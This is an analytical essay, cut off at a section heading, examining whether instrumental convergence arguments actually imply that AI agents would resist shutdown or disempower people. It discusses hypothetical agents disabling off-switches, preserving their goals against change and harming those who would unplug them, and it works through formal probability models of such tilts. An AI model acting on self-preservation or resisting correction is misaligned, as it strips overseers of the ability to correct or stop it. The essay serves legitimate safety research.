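# From Keeping Options Open to Resisting Human Shutdown and Control: The Missing Premises

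## The inference from keeping options open to resisting people

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) would find many of the same means worth pursuing. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have used the thesis to argue that a very capable machine could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, because people can switch it off and take up resources it could use.

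Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to prove versions of the thesis. Several of their results concern an agent whose desires are unknown, so an observer treats them as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. Other things being equal, such an agent is more likely to pick an act that leaves it many later choices than one that leaves it few, though it may still be unlikely to pick either. Many readers take this as a prediction of shutdown resistance, meaning that the agent would act to prevent, delay or undo a shutdown by people. Some also take it as a prediction of disempowerment, meaning that people would lastingly lose the ability to steer what happens, including what the agent does. Neither prediction follows without further premises about what people can do to the agent, what the agent would lose by resisting, how often resistance works, and what the agent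 wants.

### Desires, expected utility and decision trees

Suppose Ana can buy lunch at a stall outside her office, which sells sandwiches, or at a market hall ten minutes away, which sells soup, curry and noodles. A desire function assigns a number to each of the four possible outcomes, higher where her desires are better satisfied. Say the sandwich gets 6, soup 2, curry 9 and noodles 4. A decision tree lays out her choices in the order she makes them. At the first fork she picks the stall or the hall, and the hall branch leads to a second fork, where she picks one of the three dishes. Working backwards, Ana sees that she would pick the curry at the hall, so going there is worth 9 to her and going to the stall is worth only 6.

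Now suppose the hall sometimes closes without notice, and on those days she eats nothing, which she rates at 0. To compare the two acts, she needs the expected utility of each, which is the sum of her ratings of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. If the hall is open four days in five, walking there has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2, and she should walk. If it is open only half the time, walking has an expected utility of 4.5, and she should buy the sandwich.

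Suppose a stranger knows nothing of Ana's tastes. If the hall is certain to be open and the four numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve, each dish has a one in four chance of coming top. Ana can get three of the four dishes only by walking to the hall, so the stranger can predict that she walks with probability 3/4, though nothing about the hall itself attracts her. This calculation ignores how she feels about the ten-minute walk, so 3/4 is too high if she hates walking. Walking to the hall here is an example of option preservation, which means choosing an act because it leaves more choices available later, and the raised probability is a tilt in its favour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow derives a tilt of this kind for decision trees far more general than Ana's.

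### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Two of these are the tendencies to protect themselves and to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

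The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a catchier version, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, spell it out as a robot's reasoning. The robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, therefore it must disable its off-switch, and it had better taser all the other customers in Starbucks too. The example is a joke, but in four lines it moves from survival to violence against bystanders who had no control over the switch. Russell does not think every desire leads there, and Russell (2019) also presents the slogan next to the claim that a robot uncertain about its objective will not behave this way.

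Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard form and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, want only to calculate the decimals of pi. Because this is a claim about what is possible, it doesn't establish which goals engineers will in fact produce. Treating a machine's desires as a random draw requires a further assumption. Gallow grants that assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that training a machine for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task.

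Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has two parts, joined by the word "implying". The first is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. He kept nearly the same wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also wrote of beginning to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

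Gallow distinguishes the thesis's claim that something would be useful for an agent to have from its claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, but hardly anyone sets out to become one, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. The common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to get power is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean only that power would be useful once obtained, which is easy to show and, on some definitions of power, true by definition. Or it may mean that seeking power is the agent's best course, which one would have to show to forecast its behaviour.

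*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a recent version of the argument. It concedes that factories do not serve every possible goal, but argues that a realistic AI would have many strange goals, at least one of which would probably benefit from factories, and so the AI would likely want to build a lot of infrastructure. That conclusion does not follow from one goal benefiting. If a factory would serve one of an agent's goals but the effort of building it would set back three others, not building it may have higher expected utility.

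Some people have objected to Gallow that costs matter less for a superintelligence, since it could get resources and technology so easily. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about its desires. This seems right for costs such as damage to something the agent cherishes. It is less convincing for the chance of failure, which tends to fall as ability rises, whatever the agent wants. Bostrom is more careful here in his discussion than in his official statement of the thesis. He allows that a technology may cost more to develop than it is worth to the agent, that agents that cannot expand easily may often find it not worth investing in more resources, and that rivals of similar power complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands.

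### Four claims, and what separates them

The inference from open options to conflict with people runs through four claims.

1. Randomly drawn desires tilt an agent towards acts that leave it more choices later.
2. They tilt it towards its own survival.
3. They favour resisting people who would switch it off.
4. They favour disempowering people.

Read quickly, each looks like the one above it in other words. Each in fact needs something that the one above does not contain.

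A bias towards acts that might bring more choices does not imply a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either accept a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game stops after ten rounds, there are eleven plans, ranging from taking the safe option at once to playing all ten rounds. An agent that is equally likely to adopt any of these plans, and then sticks to it, plays the first round with probability 10/11, because further choices come only after playing. An agent that plays all ten rounds has about a 16% chance of surviving. Random desires are also as likely to assign high values to outcomes in which the agent is dead as to any other outcomes.

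Bostrom gives a different argument for survival. If an agent's goal concerns the future, and the agent could act then to advance it, the agent has a reason to survive. He adds that software can copy itself, so the survival of one particular machine may matter little to an agent if a copy shares its goals.

A machine can have reason to survive without having reason to resist people. Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It needs to keep running until it gets back. If its owner switches it off at ten every night and it is now noon, it would be a mistake for the machine to spend fifteen minutes disabling the switch, because that would only delay the milk.

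A little algebra gives the general case. Let *p* be the probability that people switch the agent off if it does nothing about it, and *r* the probability that they manage it even though it resists. Let *V* be the value the agent expects from running on, *S* the value it expects if people shut it down, and *c* the cost of the attempt, all measured by its own desire function. Doing nothing has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*V* + *pS*. Resisting has (1 − *r*)*V* + *rS* − *c*. Subtract the one from the other, and resisting is better exactly when

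(*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*.

If survival is useful, it follows only that *V* is greater than *S*. For the milk machine, *p* is close to zero, so the left side is also close to zero, and a fifteen-minute delay outweighs it. Clumsy resistance may even alarm the owner into acting sooner. In that case, *r* is higher than *p*, the left side is negative, and the agent should not resist even if trying has no other downside.

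The inference from keeping options open to resisting people needs two more premises. The first is that people can and might close off futures the agent could otherwise reach. The second is that resisting them requires a small enough sacrifice, and is likely enough to work, to be worth it by the agent's own desires. Omohundro's one-sentence argument takes both for granted. But the second can be false, since a chess machine that leaves the board to guard its plug may run out of time and lose the game.

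*Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, raises the possibility that people build a second superintelligence, which would compete with the first for the universe's resources or even destroy it. On this view, people are dangerous even to a machine that nobody intends to switch off, and the machine has a deadline it doesn't control. This considerably widens the threat premise, but it doesn't show that acting against people early would succeed, which is a matter for the cost premise.

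The remaining step in the argument goes from resisting people to disempowering them. Suppose a roboticist plans to unplug a chess robot at five o'clock, but its game will not end until six. The robot locks the door for an hour, finishes the game, and unlocks the door. It has resisted shutdown without disempowering the roboticist, who can do everything at six that he could do at five, including unplug it. Disempowerment is lasting, so it benefits a robot only if the threat it faces is also lasting.

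*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 essay on Omohundro's website, contains this extra assumption. The robot in the essay believes that the roboticist will *persist* in trying to unplug it, so it acquires the goal of stopping him permanently. The essay also states that nothing in the robot's simple chess goal counts against murder. This is the indifference premise, that the agent gives little or no weight to human welfare or wishes. Russell builds the same premise into the coffee example. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, he specifies that fetching coffee is the robot's *sole* directive, and only then concludes that it has a strong incentive to disable its switch or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. In the inequality above, harm to people is part of *c* only if the agent minds it.

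Bostrom's conclusion is more conditional than people who repeat it tend to notice. He says that an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible", to eliminate potential threats. In a footnote he adds that human beings *might* constitute such threats and certainly constitute physical resources. He also accepts that in some situations the agent's best course would be to promote human welfare. He worries that the agent would destroy people as soon as it expected to get more decimals that way than by cooperating with them.

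Gallow also points out that a world without people might offer the agent fewer choices, because other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on it, much as a mayor has more decisions to make than a hermit. If so, the tilt towards more choices could favour keeping people around, and anyone who concludes the opposite has to argue that people would close off more of the agent's choices than they bring.

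### More likely than an alternative, and likely

All four claims are about relative probability. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a deliberately weak sense, if an agent choosing among *n* acts picks it with a probability above 1/*n*. With ten acts available, an act with a 15% chance counts as convergent, even though the agent does something else 85% of the time. Gallow gives the example of a person asked to name a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it is still very unlikely. Similarly, a machine with random desires could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to gardening, and still be very unlikely to do either.

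A forecast that depends on several tilts in a row is also weaker than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 60% chance of preserving its options, a 60% chance of protecting its survival given that it does so, a 60% chance of resisting people given both, and a 60% chance of disempowering them given all three. The chance that it does all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A 13% chance of people permanently losing control would be alarming and could justify a great deal of caution, but it would not make that loss the default outcome.

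## Proofs with randomly drawn desires: how large the tilt is

The stranger who predicted Ana's lunch could put the chance at 3/4 only by assuming that her ratings were independent draws from one bell curve and that she didn't mind the walk. Gallow assumes less about the draw, so the results are more general, but few of them include a number. If we add the stranger's assumptions back, we can calculate the tilt. It ranges from none to near certainty, depending mostly on how much the agent will get to decide later.

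### Drawing desires at random

Gallow's model starts from a finite list of worlds. A world is a complete way things could turn out, for all the agent can tell, and the agent's desire function gives each world a number. Gallow counts the desires as randomly sampled if an observer's probabilities for those numbers meet four conditions:

1. Each world's number varies continuously, so exact ties have probability zero.
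2. The observer expects the same number, μ, for every world.
3. A world is as likely to score a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
4. Learning the numbers of some worlds tells the observer nothing about the numbers of the others.

These conditions allow the spread to differ from world to world. The observer may know that the agent feels strongly about one world and mildly about another, as long as the observer has no idea whether those feelings are for or against. For some results, Gallow also assumes that all the numbers come from the same bell curve.

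The fourth condition, independence, is the hardest to believe. Under it, two worlds that differ only in the position of a pebble get unrelated numbers, even though nearly any agent that liked one would like the other.

It also matters whether the description of a world includes the agent's act. In what Gallow calls a "small world" decision, at least one world could result from either of two acts, so its description leaves out what the agent did. In a "grand world" decision, each world can result from only one act, so the agent may care about the act itself. Suppose an agent can choose any of several outcomes for certain, or press a button that delivers one of them at random. If the worlds are small, no desires make the button the single best choice, because the agent can take the outcome it wants most. If the worlds are grand, getting an outcome from the button and choosing it directly are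 different worlds, and an agent that enjoys surprises may prefer the button. Gallow proves that in every grand-world decision, each act is the single best one under infinitely many desire functions.

Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right model for predicting what a machine will do. An agent that wants digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to deal with people, and a small-world model rules out that preference from the start. Much of the earlier formal work, including the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses small worlds.

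### Acting once

According to Gallow's Proposition 3, if an agent makes only one choice, any two acts are equally likely to be the preferred one, however complicated they are and whatever their chances of success. The published proof uses characteristic functions, but the idea can be seen more simply by reflecting every number in a desire function around μ, so that a world scoring two points above μ now scores two points below. The reflected function is just as probable as the original and ranks the two acts in the opposite order. Every desire function that favours the first act is therefore paired with an equally probable one that favours the second.

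The odds are still exactly even if one act is complying with a shutdown and the other is an attempt to resist that works one time in ten. Under random desires, the world in which the attempt fails is as likely as any other to be one the agent likes. A hopeless fight seems like a bad idea only if we assume that the agent would dislike losing. In the inequality (*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*, the value of running on, *V*, may be lower than the value of being shut down, *S*, and the "cost" of resisting, *c*, may be a benefit. The claim that survival is usually worth having, or that resisting usually has a cost, requires either some knowledge of the agent's desires or some later choices for it to make.

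With three or more acts, even odds between each pair don't guarantee equal odds of coming top. Proposition 4 covers this case, for grand worlds and for numbers drawn from one bell curve. The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. If *P*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* given the act, and σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, then the act's expected utility has standard deviation

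σ × √(Σ *P*(*W*)²).

The square root equals 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even draw from four. An act with a larger value is more likely to rank either first or last. Random desires therefore tilt the agent towards acts that leave less to chance.

Gallow illustrates the effect with three curves, representing acts with about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. Gallow doesn't specify which acts these are, but by this report's own calculation, a guaranteed outcome, a coin toss and an even draw from four outcomes would produce those percentages. So replacing the guaranteed outcome with the four-way lottery lowers an act's chance of being chosen by about nine percentage points.

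It is hard to infer from this tilt that an agent would fight people. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources or developing technology should in general leave less to chance, and an agent that improves its own mind can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. If the agent is new and disruptive, its survival may make the future harder to predict than its death would. The proposition concerns the whole course of action, including whatever people do while the agent tries to get rid of them, even if a world without them might be more predictable. By that measure, shutting down quietly could well leave the least to chance.

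Proposition 5 shows that in a grand-world decision among *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has a 50% chance of beating any one rival. Once it has beaten one, it is more likely to be an act the agent rates highly, so its chance of beating the next is at least 50%, and multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. Proposition 3 implies that an act's probability of being chosen is also at most 50%, because it must beat every rival and it beats any one of them only half the time. In a one-off decision, random desires can therefore never make resistance more likely than not.

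### Acting now and choosing again later

That ceiling no longer applies once an act leads to further choices. The prediction then depends on how the agent plans, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, as Ana did, and takes its own later choices as given. A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best.

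Gallow separates the two with a puzzle about an agent that wants only paperclips and always picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had picked. A predictor who is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it will hand one back tomorrow, and nothing if it won't. Today the agent may give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hasn't heard the prediction, it will hand one back tomorrow, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. If it has heard, it won't, because handing one back would lose a paperclip and tell it nothing new. The sophisticated chooser foresees this, gives up the 90 and ends up with 9. The resolute chooser keeps the 90, hands back one paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind itself in advance behaves like the resolute chooser.

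Such cases need a predictor or something similarly odd. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses the standard model, in which an agent has fixed desires and ranks each position by the best prospects it offers, whatever the agent did before. In the games that follow, such an agent would do the same thing on either theory, though the explanations differ.

The simplest of the games is Gallow's "Take or Wait". Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Gallow leaves the number of prizes open, so suppose there are five, *a* to *e*, and that an agent who waits until the last day is left with only *e*. Suppose also that the agent's desires for the five resulting worlds are independent and identically distributed.

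A resolute chooser has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and four begin by waiting, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated chooser compares *a* with the best of the other four prizes. Prize *a* has an even chance of beating any one of them but only a 20% chance of beating them all, so this agent also has an 80% chance of waiting. With a hundred prizes, the figure would be 99%. A tilt towards keeping options open can therefore be very large, but the observer cannot tell from it which option the agent is keeping open, because each of the five prizes still has a 20% chance of being the one it ends up with.

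The 80% figure depends on the assumption of identical distributions. Under Gallow's four conditions alone, the chance of waiting can range from about 50% to about 94%. If the agent's feelings about *a* are far stronger than its feelings about the other four, *a* ranks first nearly half the time. If they are far milder, *a* sits close to μ and ranks first only when all four others fall below it, which happens with probability 1/16.

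The same reasoning gives a tilt towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow describes an agent that can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. With grand worlds, the agent compares keeping and getting *a*, keeping and getting *b*, and changing and getting *a*. If the values it assigns to these three outcomes are independent and identically distributed, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them. In the small-world version, where it cares only about the prize, changing can never be better than keeping. That version excludes the third of grand-world desire functions that favour the change for its own sake.

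Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It bears on shutdown because people may want to switch a machine off in order to change what it wants, and Gallow accepts that an agent likely to preserve its desires may be unlikely to allow this. But the tilt isn't universal. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. Changing its desires is the best way for that agent to satisfy them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, goes further and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. If that is right, the 2/3 also depends on the assumption that an agent judges a change by the desires it has beforehand.

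### Having many futures and being able to choose among them

Survival leads to more possible futures than shutdown, but this makes random desires likely to favour survival only if the agent can choose among those futures. Suppose survival leads to *n* possible outcomes and shutdown to one, with independent and identically distributed desires over all of them. If the agent can choose among the *n*, it prefers survival unless the shutdown outcome is the best of the whole set, which gives survival a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1) of being preferred. For four outcomes that is 80%, and for ninety-nine it is 99%. If chance determines which of the *n* occurs, survival is a single gamble, and by Proposition 3 the agent prefers it with probability 1/2, however large *n* is.

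Partial control produces a smaller tilt toward survival than full control. Suppose survival leads to four outcomes in two pairs, and the agent picks the pair but a coin flip picks the outcome within it. If desires are drawn from a bell curve, a calculation made for this report gives the agent about a 63% chance of preferring survival, compared with 80% under full control and 50% under none. So an observer has little reason to expect an agent to fight for survival if it would have little control over what happens afterward. Anyone arguing that an agent will resist shutdown has to specify what it could do if it stayed on.

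It also has to say how likely the resistance is to work. Tarsney leaves the size of the tilt to future research, but says it would be most interesting to calculate the probability that an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. Part of that calculation is easy to do for a toy case. The agent can comply, which leads to one outcome, or resist. If resistance works, it chooses freely among three other outcomes, and if resistance fails, it gets a fifth. The values it places on the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The chances below are again new calculations.

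| Chance that resistance works | Chance that the agent resists |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 52.5% |

As success becomes less likely, the tilt shrinks and the odds approach even. They never favor compliance, because nothing in the model makes failure worse than compliance. If people could reliably make failure worse by the agent's own standards, the last figure would presumably drop below a half. But the observer would then know something about the agent's desires, so those desires would no longer be random in Gallow's sense.

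A preference can also be highly probable but weak. In Take or Wait with five prizes, the best of the four later ones exceeds the first by about one standard deviation on average. If waiting lowered the value of every later prize by one standard deviation, the 80% would fall to roughly even odds. With a hundred later prizes the average advantage is about 2.5 standard deviations, and with a million it is still under five. So as choices multiply, a random agent becomes almost certain to prefer keeping them, but the amount it would give up to do so grows only slowly. This slow growth depends on the bell curve, and a distribution that produces extreme values more often would give a different answer. The cost premise is therefore still a separate premise even where the tilt is close to 100%.

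### Risking death for more choices

In Gallow's Russian roulette game, an agent gets later choices only if it first risks death. Gallow treats every plan as equally likely and concludes that a resolute agent is "much more likely" to play the first round than to take the safe option. For a ten-round game, this assumption gives the probability of 10/11 mentioned earlier. But if the agent's desires attach to outcomes, the plans are not equally likely, because those that involve playing leave more to chance than the safe one and all share the possible outcome of dying in the first round.

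A game of at most two rounds is small enough to work out in full. It has five outcomes: take the safe option at once (*s*₁), die in the first round (*d*₁), survive it and then take the safe option (*s*₂), die in the second round (*d*₂), or survive both (*s*₃). Let each letter also stand for the agent's desire for that outcome, and let all five be independent draws from a standard bell curve. Working backwards, the agent starts playing exactly when

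*s*₁ < (1/6)*d*₁ + (5/6) × max(*s*₂, (1/6)*d*₂ + (5/6)*s*₃).

The agent declines to play only if it prefers *s*₁ to both plans that begin with a round of roulette. The margins by which it prefers *s*₁ are jointly normal with a correlation of about 0.633, so both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(0.633)/(2π), or about 0.36. The agent therefore starts playing about 64% of the time. This figure and those in the table below are new calculations, not Gallow's.

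| Most rounds allowed | Agent starts playing, if all plans are equally likely | Agent starts playing, if desires for outcomes are independent bell-curve draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 91% | roughly 75% |

The shortcut makes little difference in short games, but over ten rounds it turns odds of about three to one into odds of ten to one. The right-hand column levels off because the agent makes later choices only if it survives the earlier rounds, so each additional choice adds less than the last. Gallow also holds that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option at the start. That difference, too, comes from treating the resolute agent's plans as equally likely. If both agents maximise expected utility over the same five outcomes, both start playing 64% of the time.

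Gallow's qualitative point still holds after the correction. Random desires favour playing the first round of roulette, even though it may kill the agent. Most people would refuse to play because they want to live, a desire the random draw doesn't supply.

### Long horizons, and outcomes that resemble each other

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the models contain nothing like the acts on Bostrom's list, and that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, nearly all of the *best* plans may begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology, and that first step is what matters for a forecast. The commenter proposed a richer environment with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. The agent can nudge these numbers up or down, or use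 early steps to gain technology, intelligence or resources that make later nudges more effective. The commenter thought that, for the vast majority of random desires, the agent would clearly do better by gaining control early and using it afterwards.

Gallow replied that there are two opposing effects. If an early step leaves more choices for later, more plans begin with it, which favours it. But those plans are also less predictable, and the agent is tilted against leaving things to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be larger in the commenter's environment.

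The commenter is right about the first step. In Take or Wait, likewise, the five plans are equally likely to be preferred, but four of them begin by waiting. To remove Gallow's two effects, the commenter then suggested making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available acts the same, so that better technology would only turn nudges of 0.01 into nudges of 0.1. Under Gallow's independence condition, with identical distributions and each sequence of acts leading to its own world, this change removes the tilt altogether, because the same number of worlds lies beyond each first step and each world is equally likely to be the best. Reaching further helps only if similar worlds tend to be desired to similar degrees, because distant worlds then offer more variety than nearby ones. The commenter's environment did have this feature, since its desires came from a Gaussian process,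 a way of drawing random functions that can give neighbouring points related values. The disagreement is therefore less about long horizons than about whether desires for similar worlds are correlated.

Resemblance among the survival outcomes can also weaken the tilt. Suppose the agent can choose freely among three outcomes if it survives, and its desires for them have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and none with its desire for the shutdown outcome. If the desires are drawn from a bell curve, the agent prefers survival about 61% of the time (again a fresh calculation), rather than the 75% expected with independent desires. If the three outcomes differ only by a pebble, the figure is close to 50%. Counting outcomes as if they were independent therefore makes the tilt depend on how finely the observer divides them, and an observer could raise it by counting outcomes that differ only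 by a pebble as separate.

Tarsney drops independence and requires instead that every way of reassigning the same numbers to different outcomes be equally likely. Ties aside, that is enough for the *n*/(*n* + 1) result. But Tarsney proves that this condition can't settle every comparison. Suppose that in one position, the agent can rule out one of three outcomes and then faces even odds between the other two. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, can expect a value of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, can expect 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which position a random agent probably prefers depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that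 from our ignorance of the agent's goals.

Later writers have read Gallow's results with similar caution. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that relies on instrumental convergence, takes them to show biases, not guarantees, and concedes that the size of the biases is the open question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing about the thesis in *Philosophy of AI*, note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about the goals of AI systems, and they regard the matter as unsettled. In the comments on the draft, another reader argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces. Gallow maintained in that thread that the paper uses the most natural reading of "random", and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution the thesis is supposed to be about.

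## Proofs from the layout of the environment: why shutdown counts as losing options

The argument over which distribution of desires is the right one would matter less if some result held for all of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for results of that sort. They took the layout of an environment, meaning the map of which positions lead to which, and asked how many ways of spreading rewards over the map would favour each act. The paper reached the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, much revised, and Tarsney names it as the closest precedent for the power-seeking results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

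### States, rewards and POWER

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's acts move it between a finite number of states and it collects a reward in each state. The reward function serves as a desire function, except that it assigns numbers to single states and the agent adds them up as it goes along. A policy is a rule that picks an act for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much total reward as possible.

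The discount rate, γ, determines how much a later reward counts. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, while at γ = 1 it gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. An endless sum of undiscounted rewards would usually be infinite, so for γ = 1 Turner and colleagues compare policies by their long-run average reward per step.

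For each policy, they tally how often the agent would visit each state, discounting later visits in the same way. Write *F*(*s*) for the set of all tallies the agent could produce by starting from state *s*. That set is their version of the options open to the agent at *s*. They then define power, in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary word, as how well the agent could do from a state on average across reward functions:

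POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*B*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *B*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent can't change because it is already in *s*. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that leads only to itself has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to a neighboring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In this comparison, the agent loses a quarter of its POWER by shutting down. It keeps the rest because the average includes goals that shutdown happens to suit. If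 we knew that the agent got a reward only for being off, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER of any state. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that an agent could therefore seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, as long as it regards shutdown as best.

### "Most" as a count of permutations

A reward function gives each state a number, and each way of assigning those same numbers to the states is a permutation. Turner and colleagues write *x* ≥ₘₒₛₜ *y* when, for every reward function, at least as many permutations make *x* greater than *y* as make *y* greater than *x*. This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split is enough and ties count for neither side.

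They also apply the count to probability distributions over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reordering the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, and the count becomes a simple comparison of averages or probabilities, as in Gallow's examples.

Two theorems use this count. The one about states is:

If *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′), then POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

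"Contains a copy" means that swapping the names of some pairs of states can turn every option at *s*′ into an option at *s*. A state with more options tends to have more POWER.

The theorem about acts compares two acts, *a* and *a*′, that the agent could take at *s*. *F*(*s*, *a*) denotes the options that begin with *a*, and *P*(*s*, *a*, γ) denotes the probability that *a* is optimal.

If *F*(*s*, *a*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*, *a*′), and the agent can reach the states beyond these actions from *s* only by taking *a* or *a*′, then *P*(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ *P*(*s*, *a*′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

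The simplest way to meet the second condition is for each act to open a region of its own that nothing else leads to.

Both proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes *a*′ better than *a*, swapping the states' names and rewards together puts the rewards that made *a*′ better in states reached through *a*. Each permutation that favours *a*′ therefore has its own partner that favours *a*, so at least as many permutations favour *a* as favour *a*′. The pairing depends on the condition about regions. If a third act led into the same region, the swap might improve that act more than it improves *a*, and the partner would then favour neither *a* nor *a*′.

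### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent starts at a fork with three actions. One takes it into a room on the left, another into a room on the right, and the last into a shutdown state that leads only to itself. It can't return to the fork after any of them. Past its entrance, each room has an upper and a lower spot, and the agent can move between them. It can stay at either spot in the right room, but only at the lower one in the left room, where going up forces it to come straight back down.

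Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, where it can also settle at the upper spot. Each room has its own door. So the theorem about acts applies, and going right tends to be optimal compared with going left, however patient the agent is.

The theorem doesn't cover shutting down. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the first step, but an agent that enters a room first spends a step at the entrance, so renaming states can't turn one path into the other. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) overlooks this in an otherwise careful restatement and ranks shutdown below the left room for any discount rate.

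A small count shows that this ranking can fail. Give every state a reward of 1 except for one state, which gets 0. There are eight states, so the 0 can go in eight places. If it lands on the shutdown state, going left is better than shutting down. If it lands on the left room's entrance or its lower spot, shutting down is better. The other five places make no difference between the two. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown beats the left room by two permutations to one. (This count is not in either paper.)

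Turner and colleagues' proof about shutdown concerns a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up because one step makes no difference to a long-run average. They show that such an agent tends not to settle in any one particular state if it could settle in others instead. For example, a robot that could stand still anywhere in a room will probably not stand still forever at the exact centre, though it may well pass through it. An agent can't leave a shutdown state once it enters, so tending not to settle there means tending not to enter.

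If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfectly patient agent goes right about 47% of the time, left about 29%, and into shutdown about 24%. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the three next states, whose rewards are interchangeable, so it picks each a third of the time. These percentages are new calculations, but they agree with Turner and Tadepalli's later proof, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), that avoiding shutdown in this environment is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations.

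The 47% for the right room is about 24% for each of its two spots, so the agent is exactly as likely to end up shut down as at the upper right spot. Shutdown is less likely than the alternatives combined because it is one place and they are several, not because the agent has any particular aversion to being off.

### Four end states, counted several ways

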